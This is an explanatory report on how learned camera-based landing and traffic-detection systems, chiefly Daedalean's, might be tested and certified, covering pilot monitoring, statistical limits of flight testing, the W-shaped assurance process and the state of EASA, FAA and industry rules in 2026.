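Daedalean's development display draws the runway's edges, as the neural network has measured them, over the camera image. If the outline runs along a road or cuts across the grass, the pilot can see that the guidance is wrong without knowing anything about neural networks.

The check becomes more precise as the aircraft gets closer. Suppose the image is 4,096 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, and the aircraft is on a three-degree approach to a runway 23 metres wide and 1,226 metres long. If the outline is one pixel too wide at the far end but fits everywhere else, its edges converge at the wrong point and give the wrong approach angle.

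| Distance to the runway | Error in the approach angle |
|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles | 0.7° |
| 1 nautical mile | 0.2° |
| 0.3 nautical miles | 0.03° |

A pilot glancing at a tablet will not notice that the outline is off by one pixel, so at two miles the outline can show a large error but not a slightly wrong glide path. Close to the runway, an outline that looks right is much better evidence that the angle is right.

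Some errors do not affect the outline. If the database has the wrong runway width, as it did in Florida, the outline still fits and the approach angle stays correct, but the calculated distance and height are wrong. A wrong runway slope could be worse because the system uses the stored slope to correct the glide path, so the error affects the approach angle. If the runway rises by 1% and the database lists it as level, the glide path is off by about 0.6 degrees. The outline also fits when the system has locked on to a parallel runway, so the pilot has to check which runway it is. Because the outline comes from the network's six measurements, it cannot reveal a fault in the software that later converts them into a position and smooths the result.

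The FAA project did not cover how the final display should look, but this matters for safety because a pilot studying an outline on a tablet is not looking through the windscreen.

### Is a fair-weather adviser worth having?

One objection to restricting advisory equipment to good weather is that pilots can then use it only when they could land without it, and not in fog or darkness, when help would be most valuable. In good weather, it adds another display to watch and another possible source of wrong information.

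Balduzzi and colleagues reply that pilots make mistakes in good weather too. They note that large shares of accidents happen during landing and in visual conditions, and they cite a European estimate that about 20% of accidents involve human error. The same source ranks perception as the highest human risk factor. The results of Murray and colleagues support this argument, because people who can see a runway clearly may still misjudge the approach angle by a degree or two, an error that an accurate display would help reduce.

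The accident figures do not show how many accidents the display would prevent. It is unclear whether the 20% refers to all accidents or only to landing accidents. If it refers to landing accidents, which make up 41% of the total, human error during landing accounts for about 8% of all accidents. Some of these accidents happen after the guidance has ended. Benbassat, Abramson and Williams (2002), in *Comparative Approach to Pilot Error and Effective Landing Flare Instructions*, report relatively high accident rates for the flare, when the pilot levels off just above the runway.

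The reply also weakens the safety argument. If pilots need the display because they judge approach angles poorly, they will also have trouble noticing when it is wrong. Pilots can see very large errors, and very small ones do no harm, but an error of one or two degrees may be too small to notice and still large enough to be dangerous. The Florida flights did not test whether pilots fly better approaches with the display. A trial could measure both the benefit and the risk by having pilots fly with and without it, and sometimes giving them deliberately wrong guidance.

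### Non-required safety-enhancing equipment

The United States has a simplified approval process for equipment that no regulation requires but that is likely to improve safety. According to the FAA (2022), the process extended an approach that had worked well for angle of attack indicators, which help pilots avoid stalling. FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016) covers small aeroplanes and helicopters but excludes large airliners and unmanned aircraft. It lists traffic displays, terrain warnings and autopilots as possible examples.

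The safety evaluation assumes that the equipment will fail, however unlikely that is. To use the simplified process, the maker must show that no failure would have more than a minor effect. The maker can then propose an industry standard for the design, and the FAA may approve the equipment based on the maker's signed statement that it meets the standard. This approval covers design and production, but not installation on a particular aircraft.

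The documentation must state that the equipment does not replace any required system and provides no operational credit. For example, having a vision display would not allow an operator to land in worse weather. This rule preserves the pilot's ability to land without the equipment, but it also limits the equipment's use to the conditions in which critics consider it least useful.

If a failure could have more than a minor effect, the equipment must meet the ordinary system safety rules. Daedalean's landing display would have to meet them, because Balduzzi and colleagues class unannounced wrong guidance as major. One aim of their project was nevertheless to inform future requirements for neural networks in this category of equipment. To use the simplified process, an applicant would have to show that pilots can catch wrong guidance with only a slight loss of safety margin or increase in workload.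 The evidence on monitoring and reaction times gives little support for that.

The FAA also recommends keeping a database of units delivered and user feedback to find out whether the equipment improves safety. The database could reveal faults that did not appear in a short test campaign, but it would not include wrong guidance that pilots did not notice, unless an accident investigation uncovered it.

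### When the software steers

If a pilot doesn't respond to an advisory display, the aircraft continues on the path the pilot was already flying, but in a closed-loop test, a lack of response lets the software's error continue. Balduzzi and colleagues say that an autonomous landing system needs an independent cross-check because unannounced wrong guidance could be catastrophic. The crew provides that cross-check in a closed-loop test, so the safety argument depends entirely on whether they can recognise the error and disconnect the software in time.

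Disconnecting the autopilot may not be enough. In their second study, Beringer and Harris simulated a fault in the electric trim, which adjusts the tail to hold the nose at a chosen angle. The trim motor kept pushing the nose down. Pilots could stop it for as long as they held down the disconnect button, but only pulling a circuit breaker stopped it for good. Thirteen of 24 pilots did not recover before the aircraft flew too fast or came too close to the ground, and an audible alarm made no detectable difference. The test was harsher than reality, because the autopilot the researchers based the simulation on disconnects itself when the trim runs away. It still shows why test teams need a single, well-rehearsed action that removes all of the software's influence on the controls.

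They also need enough height. At 80 knots, an aircraft on a three-degree path descends at about 2.2 metres a second. If the software doubles the angle to six degrees at a height of 29 metres, the aircraft reaches the ground in less than seven seconds. A pilot who takes 5.9 seconds to disconnect has about one second left to stop the descent. From 150 metres, the aircraft would take about 35 seconds to reach the ground after the same error. A test team can therefore make early closed-loop approaches much safer by ending them well above the runway and agreeing beforehand how far off course the aircraft may go before the pilot takes over.

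Pilots also have little time to react on the runway. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that uses camera images to steer the aircraft towards the centreline after touchdown. It considers one version that a human can override and another with no human involved, and assumes assurance level A for the system. An earlier example in the same research programme required only level D because its failure was minor. At 60 knots, an aircraft pointing 5 degrees away from the centreline moves sideways at 2.7 metres a second and would go from the middle of a 30-metre-wide runway to the edge in less than six seconds. The pilots who disconnected immediately took about that long to respond to the 6-degree-a-second roll.

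## What a few dozen flights can prove

A pilot can catch only a limited number of errors, so errors also have to be rare. The most direct way to measure their rate is to count them in flight. But a system that fails tens of thousands of times more often than the rules for automatic landing allow could still make a few dozen flawless landings.

### The bound from flawless landings

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each landing, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ landings without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any $p$ that would give such a flawless run less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

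$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$.

If ATTOL made thirty automatic landings, as Airbus's figures imply, and all of them succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5% per landing. If Wayfinder's network guided only five of them, the upper bound for that network is 45%. The true rates may be far lower.

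A campaign with failures gives a higher limit. If two of the twenty Florida approaches produced wrong guidance, as the appendix by Balduzzi and colleagues indicates, the corresponding limit is 28%. That figure applies only to similar flights with the same prototype and mix of runways.

Short campaigns are much better at exposing common faults than rare ones. In thirty landings, a fault that occurs on one landing in ten has a 96% chance of appearing at least once, while one that occurs on one in a thousand has a 3% chance. A single day of testing in Florida revealed the slow detector and a wrong runway width.

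### The rates required of automatic landing

EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) sets limits on where an aircraft may touch down when it lands automatically. It must touch down between 60 and 823 metres past the threshold. On a runway 45 metres wide, the outer wheels must stay within 21 metres of the centreline. Each limit may be broken in no more than one in a million landings on average, or generally one in 100,000 when one condition, such as the aircraft's weight, is at its worst value.

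EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) sets a stricter limit for landing systems designed to keep working after a single fault. Total loss of such a system close to the ground must be "extremely remote", which American guidance defines as a probability of no more than one in ten million per flight hour or per landing.

| Event | Highest acceptable rate per landing | Flawless landings needed to show it |
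|---|---|---|
| Touchdown outside a limit, one condition at its worst | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Touchdown outside a limit, on average | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |
| Total loss of the landing system close to the ground | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million |
| Catastrophic failure | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion |

The last column comes from the $3/n$ rule. At five landings per flight, three million landings would take 600,000 flights.

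### Butler and Finelli's argument

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate the failure rates required of life-critical software. It treats software as having a failure rate because inputs arrive from the surroundings more or less at random, and some of them trigger a mistake. This describes a trained network well, because the scene in front of the camera keeps changing.

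If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a tester would wait, on average, more than 1.1 million years to see it fail once. Running 10,000 copies at the same time would still take 114 years.

Developers who fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement may still face an impractically long wait. Butler and Finelli tried this approach with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

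Another possible shortcut is to run several separately written programs and compare their answers. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal the difference. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence predicts. The same doubt about independence applies to the two networks that read airport signs, and even more to the four similar networks in Daedalean's landing system.

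Butler and Finelli also considered testing faster than real time, which computers can do with recorded images. They pointed out that someone still has to check whether each answer is correct. Daedalean's camera takes a picture every sixth of a second, but an annotator needs about 20 seconds to mark the runway in each picture, or 120 times as long.

The argument applies only to failure rates below one in ten million per hour, and Butler and Finelli accept that tests can measure higher ones. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic and argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

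Test flights could show that failures are rare enough for some advisory uses of learned vision, but not for others. Under the limits for large aeroplanes, showing this for a minor failure would take about 3,000 failure-free hours, which a few aircraft could fly in a year or two. A major failure, such as unannounced wrong guidance from an advisory landing system, would require 300,000 hours, or three years of flying by a hundred aircraft at 1,000 hours a year each. Equipment already in service could conceivably accumulate that many hours, but a test campaign could not.

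### How flights validate a simulation

To show that a conventional automatic landing system meets the one-in-a-million limit, the applicant simulates a very large number of landings, varying the aircraft's weight and balance, the wind, the turbulence, the errors in the radio signal and the tolerances of the equipment. The applicant then checks the simulation against real landings. EASA notes that programmes of 100 landings are typical.

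A count of 100 flawless landings would show only that the failure rate is below 3%, by the zero-failure bound. Engineers can also use the data from those landings to estimate the spread of touchdown points, to within about 7% if the points follow a bell curve, and to compare each recorded flight path with the simulated one. They can then use the simulation to study rare cases, such as a heavy aircraft in a strong crosswind with a poor radio signal.

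The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (2026) takes the same approach for landings in poor visibility. For systems that guide a pilot flying by hand, it typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones, because pilots differ.

Regulators limit how far simulation can extend flight results. An applicant who has made 10 to 15 landings at an airport 5,000 feet above sea level can use simulation to support approval up to 8,000 feet. At 11,000 feet and above, simulation cannot be used this way. If the applicant cannot find wind as strong as the limit it wants approved, EASA may accept four landings in wind at least 80% as strong, provided that the system has margin left and the simulation matches the flights.

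This works because engineers know what to vary. Elevation is a single number with a well-understood effect on the air, and EASA and the FAA publish standard models of wind and radio signal errors. These rules include no comparable model of what a camera sees. A runway's appearance depends on its paint, surroundings, shadows and haze, and engineers cannot list every detail that might affect a network. They also have no scale on which a desert runway is "20% beyond" a coastal one.

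The simulation is also harder to check, because a simulated flight path can match the real one closely even when the simulated pictures do not. The engineers would have to show that the network makes the same errors on simulated pictures as on real ones, including the rare large errors that matter most. The FAA's checklist for simulating automatic landings covers aerodynamics, landing gear, weather and terrain. Its checklist for pilot-flown systems adds the view outside, including fog, rain and the light at dusk, to give a human pilot realistic cues. But a picture that is realistic enough for a pilot may still differ from a real one in ways that affect a network.

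### Daedalean's route through pictures

Daedalean proposed getting around this problem by simulating a very large number of approaches, using the kind of simulation with which it tested its Kalman filter. The simulation needs no images, only random errors like those measured on real images, so it takes very little computation. The measured errors replace the standard model of radio signal errors.

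Simply counting successful pictures instead of successful flights does not reduce the flying needed to prove a failure rate. At six pictures a second, an hour of flight yields 21,600 pictures, but a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours also becomes a limit of about one in two billion pictures, so the number of pictures required grows as fast as the supply. Daedalean's method needs less data because it measures the size of every error and assumes that the errors follow a bell curve.

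Balduzzi and colleagues divide each error by the standard deviation the network predicted for it. Write $\bar e$ for the average of these scaled errors on $n$ test pictures, $\mu$ for their true average over all pictures the system might meet, and $\sigma$ for their true spread. If the pictures are independent, then with probability $1-\delta$

$$|\mu - \bar e| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(1-\delta)\;\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

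Here $\operatorname{erf}^{-1}$ is a standard function derived from the bell curve. For a $\delta$ of one in 100 million, the margin is about $5.7\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many pictures. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that $\sigma$ is below 5, which is cautious because the spreads they observed were between 0.5 and 0.75. With a million pictures, the margin is 0.029 of a predicted standard deviation. With 2,000 pictures, the size of each of Daedalean's validation sets, it would be 0.64.

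Collecting a million test pictures would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, or roughly 1,850 approaches at 90 seconds each. Marking them would take 20 professional annotators about six weeks. Balduzzi and colleagues took the averages from their validation pictures and assumed "optimistically" that a million test pictures, which they did not collect, would give the same results.

The tiny $\delta$ is the chance of drawing a misleading set of test pictures, not the chance of a dangerous error. The bound limits the average error, and Balduzzi and colleagues derive a similar one for the spread. But any estimate of how often very large errors occur still assumes that the errors follow a bell curve at its extremes, where their data fitted it worst.

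Their results also raise a doubt about the Kalman filter's assumption that errors average zero. For four of the six numbers describing the runway, the calculated range for the true average error excludes zero. The largest bias, in the horizontal position of the vanishing point, is small, at about 0.28 of a predicted standard deviation, but this figure leaves out the runway with biased errors.

### Errors that last three seconds

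Successive pictures are not independent, because they show almost the same scene. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long errors persist using the integrated autocorrelation time:

$$\tau = 1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{M}\rho(t)$$

Here, $\rho(t)$ is the correlation between errors $t$ pictures apart, and $M$ is a cutoff that leaves out the noisy estimates at long intervals. A run of $\tau$ successive pictures carries roughly as much information about the average as one independent picture. On the training approaches, $\tau$ corresponded to 2.7 to 3.5 seconds, depending on which number the network was estimating.

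Balduzzi and colleagues did not apply this result to their bound, but an illustrative calculation shows its effect. Three seconds spans 18 pictures, so a million pictures count as only about 56,000 independent ones. The margin widens by a factor of $\sqrt{18}$, from 0.029 to 0.12. Restoring the original margin would take 18 times as much flying, or about 830 hours. Annotators would not need to do 18 times as much work, because they could mark about one picture in 18.

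The method still works after this correction alone, because the cautious assumption about $\sigma$ leaves enough margin for a fourfold widening. But three seconds may be too short for unfamiliar scenes. On one approach at Buochs that Daedalean had kept out of training, errors in the inclination angle stayed correlated for six seconds, though the correlations in most of the other errors faded faster.

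The calculation of $\rho(t)$ also subtracts the average error of each approach before comparing pictures. If the network places the vanishing point too far left throughout an approach, that constant error is removed. The three seconds therefore describe only how long deviations from the approach's average error last.

### The chance of losing the runway

Correlation matters far more when safety depends on a run of failures. The tracker drops a runway after a set number of consecutive misses. For $N$ pictures, a miss rate $p$ and a limit of $k$ misses, the chance of this happening at least once is approximately

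$$P \approx N\,(1-p)\,p^k$$

With a miss rate of 10% over five minutes, or 1,800 pictures, this matches Balduzzi and colleagues' figures: 0.016 for a limit of five misses and $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ for ten. Each extra miss that the tracker tolerates divides the probability by ten, but only if the misses are independent. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed independence for simplicity and wrote that a complete assessment would include correlations.

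Suppose instead that the detector still misses 10% of pictures overall, but that after one miss it misses the next picture with probability $r$. The expected number of runs of at least $k$ misses is then about $N\,p\,(1-r)\,r^{k-1}$, which gives these illustrative figures:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Runway lost within five minutes, limit of five misses | Runway lost within five minutes, limit of ten misses |
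|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1.6% | 0.000016% |
| 30% | 64% | 0.25% |
| 50% | Over 99% | 16% |

At 50%, the average run of misses lasts two pictures, or a third of a second, yet the risk with the higher limit is about a million times what it would be if misses were independent. If the misses were correlated for three seconds, losing the runway would be almost certain even with the higher limit. The three-second figure comes from the network that measures the runway, not from the detector, so the detector's value of $r$ is unknown. Without that value, the figure of $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ is a poor guide to how often a pilot would lose guidance.

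### Picture, approach or runway?

Pictures that share a cause of error provide little additional evidence, so the amount of evidence from a campaign depends on what its errors have in common. A brief glitch in the network may affect one picture. Low sun or a dirty lens can affect a whole approach, and worn markings or an unusual background can affect every approach to a runway.

Statisticians describe this with the share $\rho$ of the errors' variance that is common to a group of $m$ pictures. The number of independent pictures that would be equally informative is

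$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The table applies this to the assumed million pictures. The one-tenth share is an example, since nobody has published the real value. Fourteen is the number of airports in Daedalean's data, counting one runway at each.

| What the errors have in common | Equivalent independent pictures | Margin on the average error, in predicted standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
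| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 0.029 |
| Correlation over three seconds | 56,000 | 0.12 |
| A tenth of the variance within each of 1,850 approaches | 18,000 | 0.21 |
| A tenth of the variance within each of 14 runways | 140 | 2.4 |

In the last case, more flying at the same airports would hardly help. Even if the spread were 1 instead of 5, the margin would be about 0.5, which is far too wide to rule out a harmful bias. The runway that Balduzzi and colleagues excluded suggests that errors shared across a runway do occur.

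The runway is therefore the safest unit to count when making a claim about runways the system has never seen. If a system worked flawlessly on 14 runways chosen at random, it could still fail on up to 19% of the others under the zero-failure bound. The limit would be 1.5% for 200 runways, roughly the number of airports Acubed had visited by 2025, and 78% for the two runways Airbus reported in January 2020. Campaigns also rarely choose airports at random, and data coverage matters because an average over coastal runways is a poor guide to performance in deserts.

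A new version of the software complicates the count further, because retraining can make a network worse, as it once did with TaxiNet. Engineers can run the new version on all the recorded pictures, but they have to fly the closed-loop landings again.

A maker could avoid much of the problem by seeking approval only for runways where it has already tested the system. The landing approach would then be the natural unit to count, because the system would no longer have to cope with unknown runways. EASA's landing rule is a partial precedent, since it allows an applicant to assess performance at a particular runway, where the slope and elevation are known, against the looser limit of one in 100,000. The maker of a camera system would have to fly enough approaches at each runway to cover different seasons and light, and check again after the airport repainted or resurfaced the runway.

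## From test flights to certification

Test flights cannot show that rare failures are rare enough, so regulators also want evidence of how engineers built and checked the network. The most developed plan for producing it is the W-shaped process, which EASA and Daedalean worked out in two joint projects between 2019 and 2021. Avidyne and Daedalean then sought approval for a traffic detector, PilotEye. As of early December 2026, neither company had announced a certificate for it, and no learned-vision system for landing, taxiing or traffic detection appears to have been certified.

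### The W-shaped process

Aircraft engineers usually draw development as a V. Going down the left side, they break the aircraft's requirements into requirements for each system and then for each piece of software or hardware. Going up the right side, they test the pieces, then the systems and finally the aircraft. For a network, the V becomes a W because engineers in effect build the network twice. They train it on powerful computers on the ground and check it, then rebuild it for the equipment that will fly and check it again.

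The work starts with requirements, which for ordinary avionics cover software and hardware. Balduzzi and colleagues add data requirements, which set out the conditions the network must handle. These can't be tested on their own, so they are always paired with the software or hardware that runs the network.

The team then collects pictures that match the data requirements and divides them into training, validation and test sets. Ideally, a separate team builds the test set from the written requirements alone. If its pictures differ greatly from the developers', the requirements were probably too vague.

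Before training starts, the developers choose performance metrics and the values the network must reach. Setting these targets early keeps the developers from lowering them later to suit a network that performs poorly. They also list the network designs they will try, since a more complex design may need more data.

Training is largely trial and error, and the developers have to record each attempt and what they expected from it. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with four training runs. In the first, the error on the training pictures fell while the error on the validation pictures rose, which meant the network was memorising. In the second, a simpler network and more heavily altered pictures stopped the memorising, but the errors on both sets were too high. In the third, varying the size of the weight adjustments during training brought the two errors closer together, but they still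 missed the target. The fourth run, with smaller adjustments and further alterations to the pictures, met it.

At the middle peak of the W, the developers run the chosen network on the test set, look for systematic errors and study how small changes in the image affect its output. At this stage, Daedalean found the larger errors on runways left out of training, even though the network had reached its training target.

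Engineers then move the network to the flight equipment. A specialised chip will probably replace the graphics processor, and they may store the weights with fewer digits or remove some of them to save computing time. Any of these changes can alter the output, so they run the data through the converted network again. They also check that the network runs fast enough and that its errors have the expected effect on the software that uses its output, such as the Kalman filter. Because they are testing the version that will fly, they have less need to prove that every tool used in training worked correctly.

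The machine-learning part of the process ends with an independent check. Reviewers confirm that no test images leaked into training and that the data matches the requirements, and they account for any differences between the training computers and the flight equipment. Ordinary testing against the requirements follows.

### Why developers must not train on the test set

The rule has a mathematical basis. Suppose a team compares $k$ networks on $n$ independent pictures and measures the share of pictures each one gets wrong, $E_{\text{test}}$. If the team fixed the networks before seeing the pictures, a standard result bounds each network's true error rate $E_{\text{out}}$ on pictures of the same kind. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $k$ networks satisfy

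$$E_{\text{out}} \le E_{\text{test}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 100,000 pictures and a $\delta$ of one in a million, the margin is 0.8 percentage points for a single network and 1.0 for a thousand. Comparing a limited number of finished networks therefore widens the margin only slightly.

Training, however, chooses among all possible values of the weights. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. With 100,000 training pictures, the formula then gives a margin of 10.5, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. More refined bounds exist, but a separate test set avoids the problem. If developers keep adjusting the network after seeing its test results, they are in effect training on the test set, and the small margin no longer applies.

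Even a margin of 0.8 percentage points allows errors on nearly one image in a hundred, so the system still needs filters and monitors to keep those errors from producing wrong guidance.

In the FAA project, Daedalean tried out the left half of the W-shaped development process much more thoroughly than the right half. Balduzzi and colleagues had no test set, so they demonstrated the test-set analysis on validation images. Moving the model to the prototype's computer involved little more than converting its file format.

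### Joint research that binds neither agency

The two projects with EASA were Innovation Partnership Contracts, in which a company benefits from the agency's expertise and the agency gets an early look at a new technology. The project that produced the 2020 report used landing guidance as its example and proposed the W-shaped process. EASA called the report "a first major step" towards defining learning assurance, and planned to generalise and complete the guidelines itself.

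The 2021 report used traffic detection as its example. According to EASA (2021), it dealt with questions the earlier project had left open, including how to move a network to flight hardware, what explanations of its output people need, and how to include the network in a safety assessment. An appendix on whether graphics processors can meet the rules for airborne electronics stayed confidential until January 2024, when Cima and colleagues added it to the public version.

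EASA drew on both projects for its first guidance on machine learning, published in April 2021, which included Daedalean's landing system as an example. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, a research report on methods for approving machine learning, also uses an updated version of the W-shaped process as its reference.

The joint reports are still research, and following them does not oblige EASA or the FAA to approve anything. Daedalean also had a commercial interest in the process it helped to write. The FAA project aimed in part to find out whether that process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's certification rules. Daedalean's staff wrote the report on that question, and the FAA's notice attributes the findings to them, so the report's favourable tone does not amount to FAA endorsement.

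### What would replace the checks in DO-178C

Balduzzi and colleagues compared the process with the software standard DO-178C and listed what a project using a neural network would have to produce. The table shows the stages where the evidence changes.

| Stage in DO-178C | Usual evidence | Evidence for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plans and standards for design, code and testing | A plan for the learning aspects of certification, a data management plan, standards for network design |
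| Development | Requirements, software design, source code | Dataset requirements, training and validation sets, network design, weights |
| Review of the design | Detailed requirements traced to high-level ones | Reviews of the network design and datasets, report on how the data covers the requirements |
| Review of the code | Source code traced to detailed requirements | Analysis of the trained network's performance |
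| Testing | Results of tests against all requirements | Results on an independent test set, on the training computers and on the flight equipment |
| Review of the tests | Report on which parts of the code the tests exercised | Report on which operating conditions the test set covers |

The last row is the hardest to carry over. A program has a finite number of statements and branches, so a tool can list those the tests did not reach. There is no such list for operating conditions, so the measured coverage depends on how finely engineers divide them, as with Daedalean's count of filled boxes. An authority that accepts such evidence would also have to agree on the division.

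### PilotEye's application

PilotEye, the traffic detector advertised as spotting a Cessna 172 at 3.2 kilometres, was the first attempt to take this work through a real approval process. Future Transport-News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, a company profile, says it will be the first certified civil cockpit application with a machine-learned component.

In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing type of aircraft, in this case the addition of cameras and a computer. The FAA led the project, and EASA was to validate the result at the same time. AIN's *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (July 2022) quoted Avidyne's president, Dan Schwinn, as saying that both agencies were giving good support and that the company was trying to certify PilotEye in 2023.

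By then, according to Daedalean, the FAA had issued an issue paper (in April 2022) and EASA a certification review item. These documents are not approvals. Agencies use them when a design raises questions that the existing rules do not settle, to record how the applicant is expected to answer those questions.

In its roadmap, Daedalean expected level C approval in 2023 for both traffic detection and landing guidance that assists a pilot. It expected an upgrade to level B in 2024 for an emergency landing system that directly controls the aircraft.

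The companies' target levels were ambitious, as were their target dates. Cima and colleagues rate an unannounced failure of the advisory detector as hazardous in the worst case, which would usually require level B on a large aeroplane. The companies may have aimed for level C because the FAA's limits for light aircraft are looser.

Level B for direct control is harder to reconcile with the level A that Balduzzi and colleagues assigned to guidance for an aircraft landing itself, although a system that takes over only after the pilot is incapacitated might justify a lower level. The upgrade, which Daedalean had planned for 2024, also conflicted with EASA's guidance from March of that year, which excluded such networks from both levels for the time being.

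Both target years passed without an announced approval, and the companies have not published an explanation. The rules for judging PilotEye were also unfinished, so the delay alone does not show that it performed badly.

### Daedalean's new owner

In August 2025, the drone developer Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean. AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reported that Destinus had paused its plans for a hypersonic aircraft and would prioritize advanced uncrewed aircraft. Warwick's *Uncrewed Startup Destinus To Buy AI Avionics Developer Daedalean* reported that Destinus's products include a cruise missile that was already operational with Ukraine.

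ASDNews (2025) reported in December that Destinus had completed its purchase of Daedalean, valued at 180 million Swiss francs (about $225 million). Daedalean's team was to continue its civil work, including pilot assistance. The purchase was also meant to speed up military uses, such as navigation where satellite signals are unavailable and sensors that guide interceptors to their targets.

Military customers generally do not need a civil certificate, so Daedalean now has a market that does not depend on the unfinished civil rules. Military sales could fund further civil development or draw engineers away from it. The announcement did not give a new date for PilotEye.

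### EASA's rules in late 2026

EASA's concept papers are guidance on the evidence the agency expects from applicants. The formal rules are coming in stages, and EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and EASA presents it as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act.

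The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics in general terms. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gives 2026 as the planned year for a further proposal, which would apply that framework to individual areas of aviation. Comments on the general proposal closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses or the further proposal. The maker of a landing system therefore still had no final rules for its own product.

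EASA's terms of reference base this work on the March 2024 concept paper, so it covers advisory displays and automatic landings that a pilot oversees, but not landings that nobody supervises. The June 2026 draft extends the guidance to Level 3. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap, so any further requirements would have to come through rulemaking or a new plan.

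### The FAA's approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing methods and does not set certification requirements. It separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt. The FAA intends to start with lower-risk uses and build on experience. All the landing and traffic networks that Daedalean flew would count as learned.

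*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) calls the American and European approaches "complementary, yet presently different" and recommends ways to either harmonise them or let them coexist. The makers of PilotEye, for example, wanted approval from both agencies at once and might have to produce some evidence twice because the approaches differ.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a US research report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. The work it covers ended in September 2024, so it is better evidence of the field in 2024 than of the latest methods.

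### A joint standard limited to level C

Industry and regulators are also working on a standard that could do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, are preparing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. The standard treats a network and the data processing it needs as one unit, so engineers can apply special methods to the unit and conventional ones to the rest of the system.

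The draft standard described in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Applicants still have to do an ordinary hazard analysis first, and they cannot use the standard if the analysis results in an assurance level above C. The standard would cover Daedalean's advisory landing display but not the version that lands the aircraft on its own.

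The draft leaves out human factors. This omission matters for an advisory system because its level C rating depends on a pilot noticing wrong guidance. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a separate report on human factors, which is also still a draft.

The standard has taken much longer than planned. In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected it by the end of 2022. The first ballot at SAE, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed for June 2026. In December 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

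| Milestone | Expected date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level C approval for traffic detection and landing advice | 2023 | None announced |
| Level B approval for emergency landing | 2024 | None announced |
| Joint standard for machine learning | End of 2022, later June 2026 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| EASA's proposal for individual areas of aviation | 2026 | Still to come in September |

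After publication, the FAA and EASA would still have to recognise the standard before it became an accepted route to certification. Meanwhile, applicants can agree on methods with an authority case by case, as Avidyne set out to do.

### Merlin's route through New Zealand

Merlin, an American company, has made visible progress by that route in developing a system to fly a small aircraft from take-off to touchdown without a pilot's help. New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority leads the certification project, and the FAA takes part under a bilateral agreement so that it can later consider approval in the United States.

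In August 2026, Merlin announced that the authority had completed its third software review, which examined whether the company had tested the software against its requirements. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the review covered the flight computer, which directs the aircraft's flight path, and a component that interprets spoken instructions from air traffic control. That component also generates replies and can turn instructions about heading, altitude and airspeed into commands for the flight computer.

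The communication system uses machine learning to process language. Merlin says it has agreed with the authority on the evidence needed to evaluate this part, and has closed the issue paper on it. That is a significant step for learned software in a cockpit, but Merlin may still have to supply some of the evidence, and the review is not final certification.

Ryan describes neither component as using camera images, so Merlin's progress is not a precedent for learned vision. Speech is also easier to check from outside the aircraft. A pilot normally repeats an instruction to the controller, who can correct a wrong altitude before it causes harm. The controller can do the same for an automated system that reads back its instructions. But when a vision system measures a runway wrongly, nobody on the ground receives the measurement to check it.
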